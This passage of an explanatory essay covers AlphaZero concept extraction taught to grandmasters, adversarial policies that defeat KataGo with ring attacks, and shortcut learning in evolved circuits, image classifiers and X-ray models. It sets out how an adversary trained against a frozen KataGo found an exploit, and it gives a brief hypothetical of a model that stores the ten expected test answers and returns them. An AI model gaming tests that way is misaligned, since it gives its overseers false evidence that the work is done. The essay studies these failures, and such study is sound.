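AlphaZero's search then supplies the line it prefers and some worse lines that it considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's internal numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a worse one. Schut and colleagues look for the vector v with

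minimum ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here v is a list of numbers, unrelated to the estimated result. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and minimising it pushes most entries to zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as it stands, so a working version must include a minimum gap.

As an invented example, suppose the network had only three internal numbers, and subtracting the worse line's numbers from the preferred line's gave (2, 0.1, −1) after one move and (2, −1, 3) after two. If the weighted sum of these differences has to be at least 1 both times, the smallest solution is (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first number to separate the two lines. The real calculation involves thousands of numbers and compares the preferred line with worse lines that branch off at several points. For plans that work by avoiding something, Schut and colleagues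 reverse the inequality.

The result is a direction in the network's internal space, with no name or description. It may represent an idea chess players already know, or only the position it came from.

### More dimensions than human games

Before filtering these directions, Schut and colleagues checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games, and ran them through AlphaZero's network. They recorded the network's internal numbers for each position as a row in a table, with separate tables for the two sets of games. The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23, which feeds the choice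 of move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544.

AlphaZero's games produce patterns in more independent directions than grandmaster games do. Schut and colleagues point out that the raw inputs don't support a greater variety of boards as the explanation, since the human games had the slightly higher rank there, 730 against 728.

The comparison can't show that AlphaZero has 412 ideas that people lack. Rank is a count of dimensions, and one idea may take up several dimensions or share one with other ideas. The set with the larger rank also doesn't necessarily contain the other, and human games may well fill directions that AlphaZero's games never reach. Both sets of positions passed through a network that had trained on its own games, so it may draw finer distinctions among positions of that kind. The table also leaves out what grandmasters know but seldom get to play.

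### Two filters

The first filter required that a concept be teachable to another program. For each direction, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same inequality held, which they call prototypes. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network on less than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained it to copy the finished network on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. If it improved on those it had not seen, the prototypes had something in common that the student could learn.

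This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the rest, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill rather than the particular concept.

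The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in human games, and again from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving 17 or 18 of every thousand original candidates, down from 24. The novelty test is fairly mild because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so one would expect them to fit those games better. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero than of grandmasters, but grandmasters may still know it.

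### Queen to c1, and a pawn on h6

One of the prototypes shows how unnatural these plans can look. White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king on f8, on the right-hand side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first row so that the pieces can regroup on the left. This relieves the pressure on the king, and the plan takes so many moves that Black has time to reorganise. Schut and colleagues nevertheless say it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, and they describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. Chess players would consider each move ordinary, but the plan is hard to find because it requires stopping a strong attack.

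In another puzzle, the reason for the odd move is easier to identify. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 first, then retreats it to e3 when Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. Each side has used one extra move, and the only change on the board is the pawn on h6. After castling and some exchanges, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves the black king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

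Strong players have long known how to provoke a weakness, and queen sacrifices are famous, though usually as the start of a quick win. Here White gives up the queen and goes on developing pieces. If anything here is new, it is the combination of these ideas. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not obvious what this position shares with the others that have the same vector. They found statistical links between the vector and the named concepts of space and recapturing material, which help to describe the vector but don't define it.

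### Before and after

The four players in the study were current or former world champions and among the top 0.004% of ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they looked for the best move unaided. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and in the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

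| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept with the pawn on h6, the score rose from zero to two out of four. The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one plan "not natural". They also found the positions very complicated, and one idea hard to spot even after they had seen the solution.

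All four grandmasters improved, but the gains were small. The first player accounted for nearly half of the eleven extra solutions, and the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That error is hard to reconcile with their own counts, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to eleven puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The average is then less than three standard errors above zero, and even that assumes concepts taught to the same player are independent. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one. They have withheld the players' individual answers for privacy, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation.

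### Other explanations for the gains

Practice might explain part of the improvement. After seeing a dozen solutions full of quiet retreats and strange sacrifices, a player knows that the first natural move is probably wrong, and can score better without grasping any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but respond that top players routinely look for unobvious ideas. That may be true, but one grandmaster in the study solved none of the first twelve positions, so a general hint could still have helped a lot. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before the final test could have settled the question, but the study had none. The student programs did have a control, which was training on random positions.

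Scoring players by whether their moves match AlphaZero's also has a weakness. AlphaZero plays much better than any person, so a match is usually a good sign. But when several moves are about equally good, the score rewards a player for guessing which one AlphaZero would play, and the Ruy Lopez example shows that this can change from one training run to the next. Measuring how much a player's move reduces their winning chances would avoid this problem. Testing whether the players went on to win more games would also avoid it, but such an effect would be very hard to detect with only four professionals who play against the same rivals.

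The study also tested only concepts that a program could learn from examples, so it can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Many of the 97.6% of vectors that the filter removed may have described a single position, or nothing at all, so that figure can't be read as the share beyond human reach. The student program was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same architecture, and it may easily learn concepts that people can't, and vice versa. Finding the limits of human learning would require teaching grandmasters some of the concepts that the filter removed.

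## The simple strategy that defeats superhuman Go programs

The chess study counted grandmasters' answers as correct when they matched AlphaZero's, and the assessment of move 37 relied on KataGo. Judging moves by these programs makes sense only if a player far above human strength is rarely badly wrong. In 2022, researchers searched for positions that KataGo misjudges badly and found a family of them that human amateurs handle easily.

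For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a player whose only purpose is to exploit one particular opponent. They had some reason to expect failure. A program that learns by self-play always faces an opponent that takes advantage of its mistakes, so the easy exploits should be gone by the end of training. In an idealised form, self-play provably converges on a strategy that nobody can exploit. KataGo, their target, had been trained for more than 15,000 GPU days, measured in days of computation on a single V100, a common processor for AI research.

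### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues froze the weights of the strongest KataGo network of the time and trained a new network to play against it, because more self-play would only have produced another good Go player. The new network started with random weights and played the frozen one repeatedly. It was trained only on its own turns, so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than copy it.

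The adversary also used a different tree search. When KataGo looks ahead, it assumes that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does, which is correct in self-play. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker can do this with any program they can run, without seeing its weights. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it first played against an early version of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against the finished network with more and more search.

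The first adversary won by something close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, an area doesn't count for a player while enemy stones remain in it, even hopeless ones. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's area. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary also passed and won on the count. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. With a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo won 1,000 games out of 1,000.

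Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the corrected program. After 2,223 GPU days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, they had an adversary that won in a completely different way. It also beat the version of KataGo without the passing rule. A search step in this table is one simulation of the kind AlphaGo ran.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
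|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 search steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million steps take over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps KataGo, but very slowly. The last figure is based on only 50 games, so it could be off by a dozen points either way.

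The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet human amateurs beat the adversary. Rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of loop, but some theorists had argued that such loops become rare among strong players in games like Go.

The loop appears because KataGo's reputation rests on its average-case performance, meaning its results against ordinary opponents. Worst-case performance means the result against whichever opponent does best against it. Game theorists measure this by exploitability:

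exploitability(π) = max_σ u(σ, π) − v

Here u(σ, π) is the expected score of an opponent σ against the program π, and v is the score that perfect play guarantees. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, because that would require considering every possible opponent, but any one adversary's expected score is a lower bound on it. If a win counts as 1 and the players take each colour equally often, v is 0.5. KataGo was the best publicly available Go program of its day, but a 97.3% win rate against it at 4,096 steps means its exploitability at that setting was at least 0.473, close to the highest possible value of 0.5.

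### The ring

A group of stones stays on the board as long as at least one point next to it is free. It is alive if the opponent can never fill all of these free points, usually because the group encloses two separate spaces, called eyes.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack. The adversary places a group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the adversary then surrounds from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. The adversary eventually wins by filling the ring's last free point and capturing its stones. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimate of its probability of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

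A person can learn to do this. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help on KGS, the server whose games had trained AlphaGo. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the team. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, extra stones that the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional with nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with each program using 100,000 search steps a move. Other players have since used rings to beat several leading programs.

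His success shows that the adversary had not merely memorised a lucky sequence of moves. The strategy is a general idea that fits in a sentence or two, so it is easier to pass on than most of what the grandmasters studied in AlphaZero's games. But we learn more from it about Go programs than about Go, because it fails against a competent amateur.

### A count that goes round in circles

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, proposed an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, and in the basic convolutional design each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. Such a network could count a large group's free points by having each stone add its own to the total arriving from one side and pass the new total on to the other. This gives the right answer for a group shaped like a line or a tree,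 because the passing stops at the ends. A ring has no ends, so the totals go round again and include the same points more than once.

Suppose a ring of 20 stones has four free points, and one of its stones touches none of them. After 20 layers, the messages travelling in each direction have gone round the ring once, each with a count of 4, so the stone's total is 8. After 40 layers it is 16. If the adversary's group inside the ring has six free points, the ring will lose the race to capture because it has only four, but the count of 16 makes it appear to be winning comfortably. These numbers are invented, and the real network may not count so literally.

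Wu's evidence comes from comparing edited positions. KataGo consistently misjudged those with a closed ring, but not those where he had opened the ring somewhere and left the inner group surrounded. This is good evidence that the closed ring causes the error, but weaker evidence about how the network processes it. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation. Writing on a Go forum as lightvector, he estimated that such a rule works for more than 99.9% of the data in natural games, so training would do little to replace it with a more complicated one.

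Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal numbers for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The numbers were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly at layer 26, in a few of its channels (separate grids of numbers covering the board). Training KataGo on ring positions changed these channels in a similar way. These results show where the network responds to the ring. Double counting remains a hypothesis, because nobody has shown that these channels hold a count, or altered them to see whether the network's evaluation of the ring changes.

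The error may also involve eyes. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu mentions a rule of thumb that players also use to tell a real eye from a false one. Roughly, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four corner points around it. But in a group that loops back on itself, two eyes that look false by this rule can keep the group alive, a shape players call a two-headed dragon. A network that had learned the rule would evaluate such a group as dead, and both errors could occur in the same position.

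### Repairs

From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from positions with a ring attack already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network that searched only 32 steps a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the repaired networks for another 1,155 GPU days. It went on to win 47% of 400 games at 4,096 steps a move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. It still used rings but built them slightly differently.

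The LessWrong post, later retitled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, raised two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concept, apart from one or two bugs that more training would remove, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary would always find another. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) examined three defences, and its results fall somewhere between the two.

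The first defence was to continue the training on ring positions that KataGo's developers had already begun. By December 2023 KataGo had trained on these positions for more than twice as long as the May 2023 network had, but a retrained attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 steps. The developers added that attacker's positions to the training data. Another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 steps.

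Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needs no ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps but did less well against deeper search. It worked even though KataGo had trained under the repetition rule and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

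For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained a defender against the latest attacker and then an attacker against the new defender. Each defender learned to beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But the last attacker, with 26% of the last defender's training compute, won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. A separate attacker that had not trained against the earlier defenders won 81% at 512 steps with less than 5% of the compute. At 4,096 steps it won only 4%, compared with 97% for the original adversary against the unrepaired KataGo, so the nine rounds gave some protection. All these attackers built rings that differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but people find them about equally easy to deal with.

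The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. This should have fixed the weakness if the only cause was passing counts from neighbour to neighbour. The new program reached top human level at 32,768 steps and won two of three games against professionals. At 65,536 steps, it lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attacker. At 512 steps, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo.

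Wu's account therefore can't depend on convolution alone. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an equal with the same habits may never have to deal with unusual positions. But for *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The original adversary beat their purely convolutional network in 70.44% of games that started from positions already containing a ring. So the weakness can arise without self-play, at least in fairly small networks. Rings are rare in strong human games as well as in self-play, and that rarity may matter more than which kind of game a network is trained on.

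A network by Ju and colleagues that alternates convolutional and transformer layers lost only 23.91% of these games against the original adversary. This is the most encouraging result for a change of architecture, but nobody retrained the adversary against the new network. KataGo's own repairs also looked good until someone retrained the adversary against them.

In an undated Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved. Rings vary in size, groups vary in their eyes and free points, and fights can involve three or four groups, so there are too many combinations to cover by adding examples. In 2026 KataGo released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in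 complicated fights. Those improvements concern average performance, and finding out whether the ring attack still works would require training a new adversary.

### Has KataGo learned when a group is alive?

One reading of these results is that KataGo never learned the general rule that a group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, whatever its shape. A player who understands this rule doesn't need to learn about round and oblong rings separately, but KataGo apparently does. Tseng and colleagues conclude that even after training on many examples of a feature that amateurs easily learn, the best Go programs fail to represent it.

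This seems right about the network, but it needs qualifying for the whole program. KataGo's search applies the rules of capture exactly and gets the right answer when it reaches the capture, which is presumably why deeper search helps. The network makes the error when it judges positions that the search hasn't played out to the end. AlphaGo similarly depended on its network when it failed to find the answer to Lee Sedol's move 78. The network's rule is also more than a superficial cue. If Wu is right, it counts correctly for groups that don't form a loop, and hardly anything in the training data showed that it was limited to those groups.

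People have blind spots too. Wu says that two-headed dragons fool human players at first, and that some ask why a group that looks dead isn't. But once someone explains the idea, they usually learn it from a few examples. They correct the mistake faster than KataGo does, and their correction covers more variations.

Another reply is that nobody has ever searched a human player for weaknesses in this way. That would require a frozen copy of a champion, who forgot each game once it ended and would say what he'd play in any position. Commenters on the LessWrong post discussed such a copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The post's author expected an adversary to find only flaws that another top grandmaster could exploit, not ones that a generally weak player could use.

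Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups before a program trained to beat KataGo found it. It is therefore only weak evidence that a human champion has no such weakness if opponents haven't found one in ordinary play, even though many of them had every reason to look. Comparing KataGo with a champion is also unfair in one respect, because a champion who lost to a strange trick would study the game that evening, while KataGo's weights would stay the same. The attack partly measures this inability to learn between games, which is a different failing from misunderstanding the position.

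KataGo's strength in ordinary games is still real. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts at roughly 18 points. He lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had briefly passed 99%. He had said before the match that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought even six stones might be necessary, so the gap between KataGo and the best human players may be smaller than people had assumed. But three games are few, and Shin wouldn't claim he could win consistently with two stones.

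The reports describe his wins as ordinary good Go, with solid territory in the last game and a well-timed cut through a large group in the second. The best human player in the world needed a two-stone head start to win that way. Pelrine, using the ring strategy against an earlier version of KataGo, could give the program a nine-stone head start and still win.

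## Systems that surprised their designers by succeeding for the wrong reason

KataGo's blind spot for ring-shaped groups of stones hardly matters in ordinary games, where the program really is strong. Other trained systems have a more basic fault, because their good scores come partly from something the designers never meant to reward. An early example is an electronic circuit that a computer designed by trial and error.

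### A circuit that depended on its chip

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a chip that software can rewire. The chip is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each of which can combine signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell in that corner did and where its signals went.

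The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. The chip's cells react within a few billionths of a second, so they had to time waves with periods around a hundred thousand times longer, which many people thought was impossible.

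An evolutionary algorithm searched for the circuit. It began with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was

F = (1/10) · |k₁ · Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ · Σ i(10 kHz)|

where i is the output voltage added up over one burst, each sum covers five bursts, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that correct for quirks of the measurement. The best string survived unchanged. The algorithm made the other 49 from parents that it chose with a preference for high scores, usually by combining two of them and flipping two or three bits. The best circuit of the first generation just put out 5 volts all the time. By about generation 4,100 the output switched cleanly with the tone, and the whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

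Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find which ones mattered, keeping every change that left the circuit's behaviour intact. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them, and in one case it hardly worked at all. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

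Later measurements partly explained these cells, which lie on or beside the path of signals whose timing is critical and seem to adjust the delay. The measurements also showed that the circuit goes completely still during the high half of each wave, yet responds correctly to the length of that half within 200 billionths of a second of its end. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced this behavior. The best guess was that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the wave.

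The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. Moving the design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and it did worse on another chip of the same type.

"The wrong reason" describes this circuit only partly fairly. The circuit responds to the tones and also handles frequencies not used in testing, giving a steady output for anything above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz. But it depends on the physical details of one piece of silicon, which nothing in the score discouraged. Changing the test conditions changed the result. Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware* reports that Thompson continued the evolution on five chips under varied temperatures and other conditions,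 and that some robustness appeared in four of five cases. In a related experiment that also provided a clock signal, the evolved circuit used the clock and behaved exactly the same in a digital simulator as on the chip.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found the same kind of dependence in a circuit they evolved on a modern chip to produce pulses at a set rate. The circuit gave no output on two of three other chips of the same model, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency.

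### Meeting the score and missing the goal

Another defect of the circuit by Whitley and colleagues was that it pulsed irregularly, even on its own chip. An oscillator should have a regular beat, but the score only counted how often the voltage rose past 2 volts in one second. The best circuit reached the target count with a voltage that stayed high and dipped at irregular moments, and in repeated measurements the count was off by as much as 100.

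Thompson had avoided a similar failure with the constants k₁ and k₂. Without them, a circuit that simply connected its input to its output scored above zero, because the measuring equipment's readings for the two tones differed by under 1%. That was enough for evolution to get stuck on these useless circuits.

A neural network that plays pinball on the Atari, an early games console, is a clearer case. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the network scores far above human level without using the flippers. It moves the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then nudges the table so that the ball keeps rolling back and forth over a switch, scoring indefinitely. Although a real pinball machine would shut down after a few strong nudges, the strategy is an excellent way to get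 points in this program.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many anecdotes of surprising results from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, including cases where evolution exposed a hidden bug in the code. The anecdotes came from requests posted to the field's mailing lists. The collection is good evidence that such results happen but not of how often, since few people would write in about a run that did what they expected.

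### The horse detector and the copyright tag

Anyone who watches the pinball game can see what the network is doing. An image classifier is harder to check, because it only outputs a label.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs of horses, cars, people and other subjects. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image. Both were highly accurate on the test photographs.

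To see what the classifiers relied on, the researchers traced each decision back to the pixels. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the classifier's output f(x), for instance its score for "horse", and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the score among the parts that contributed to it. Each pixel p ends up with a share Rₚ, and the shares add up to the original score:

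Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

A heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the classifier's decision. For one horse photograph, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the picture's source.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark, which was distinctive of horses in this collection. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures were collected automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had such a watermark. Neither the organisers of the challenge nor the participants noticed this for years.

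The researchers used heatmaps to see where a classifier's score came from, and they also tested the cue directly. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's decision became much weaker, while the neural network's barely changed. This difference makes it unlikely that the cutting had simply damaged the pictures. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled as a car, the classifier labelled it as a horse.

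The tag can't explain all of the classifier's success, because only a fifth of the horse pictures had it. Later accounts have somewhat exaggerated its role. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), for example, attributes the classifier's nearly perfect performance to the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps into groups, they found four strategies. Two used the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. Another used the horse and rider, and the last used hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The classifier's accuracy therefore reflected both the shortcut and some knowledge of horses.

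The neural network also used a shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the borders of those that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network used this border to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only by grouping the heatmaps automatically.

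### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A model that succeeds for the wrong reason can do harm in medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept X-rays from a third, in Indiana, for testing. The three sources supplied 158,323 images in total.

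The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The drop probably occurred because reports mentioned pneumonia in 34.2% of cases at Mount Sinai but only 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore achieves an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. That rule can't distinguish between patients within a single hospital system, where the network's AUC was much lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

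Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It could use the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, but most other regions of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

This shows that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. So the researchers built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospital systems. Every set had 10,000 patients from each system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

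| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing which hospital a patient came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network did about equally well at the hospitals it was trained on and in Indiana. The more that knowledge helped, the better the network scored at the training hospitals, and the gap between those scores and its Indiana scores became large. Someone who looked only at results from the training hospitals would have picked the worst model for use elsewhere.

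The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.552 to 0.730 in the first row and from 0.645 to 0.819 in the middle row, so the decline in that column could partly be chance. The gap between the home and Indiana results in the unbalanced rows is much better supported.

As with the horses, the shortcut existed alongside real learning. Of the three main models, the one trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH data had the highest AUC in Indiana. The models trained on Mount Sinai alone and NIH alone scored 0.756 and 0.725, though the ranking is uncertain with so few cases.

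### Changing the cue and leaving the task alone

The designers' surprise would not have helped to distinguish these systems from better ones. AlphaZero's plans surprised the chess players who studied them, and a pinball game played without flippers would surprise most people who watched it. Surprise can draw attention to a strange method, but a shortcut can also go unnoticed for years, as the horse detector's did, because the results look just as the designers hoped.

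More than a century ago, a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts had apparently confirmed it. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know. Hans failed, though the sums were no harder, because he had been reading small cues in the questioner's posture. Machine learning researchers have since adopted his name for models that rely on unintended cues, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

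Pfungst changed the suspected cue and left the task unchanged. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph does the same. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari gives an even clearer result, because the cue is then present when the right answer is something else. The five X-ray training sets apply this idea to training. They are more informative than the Indiana test alone, because a new hospital also has different patients and ways of labelling.

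Testing on new inputs also works for language models, and it is how researchers exposed BERT's reliance on words like "not". Or suppose a model has to write a program that passes ten published tests. It could write a general program, or one that stores the ten expected answers and returns them. Both would pass, but running them on new inputs to the same problem would show which is which.

Researchers can test for a cue only if they already suspect it. Heatmaps led people to suspect the copyright tag, but people looking at heatmaps overlooked the blue borders, and nobody is known to have suspected KataGo's problem with rings before an adversary exploited it. Inspecting the procedure a network has learned can suggest more cues to test. Passing a test shows that a system doesn't rely on that cue, but it may still rely on another.

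### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The wrong cues have been easy to identify so far, since a copyright tag, for example, has nothing to do with horses. But people might also call a pattern spurious merely because they can't see it or make sense of it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that this is often a mistake.

Their subject is adversarial examples, pictures with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Many researchers had treated them as accidents of training. Ilyas and colleagues propose that the small changes alter real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

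E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over all the data. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an opponent has made the worst small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A feature can help a network classify ordinary pictures even if tiny changes to those pictures can reverse the feature. Normal training rewards the network for using such a feature because the error depends only on how useful the feature is.

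To show that these features exist, the researchers made a training set that looks completely mislabelled to a person. They took a picture of a dog, for example, and searched for a tiny change that made an ordinary classifier label it "cat". They then stored the altered picture, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

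| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. In the last row, which is the most striking, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from what people can see would call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the invisible changes, and what it learned also applied to unaltered pictures.

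This result also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others. Different networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile features. In support of this, Ilyas and colleagues found that the original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the types of network that learned best from the altered pictures.
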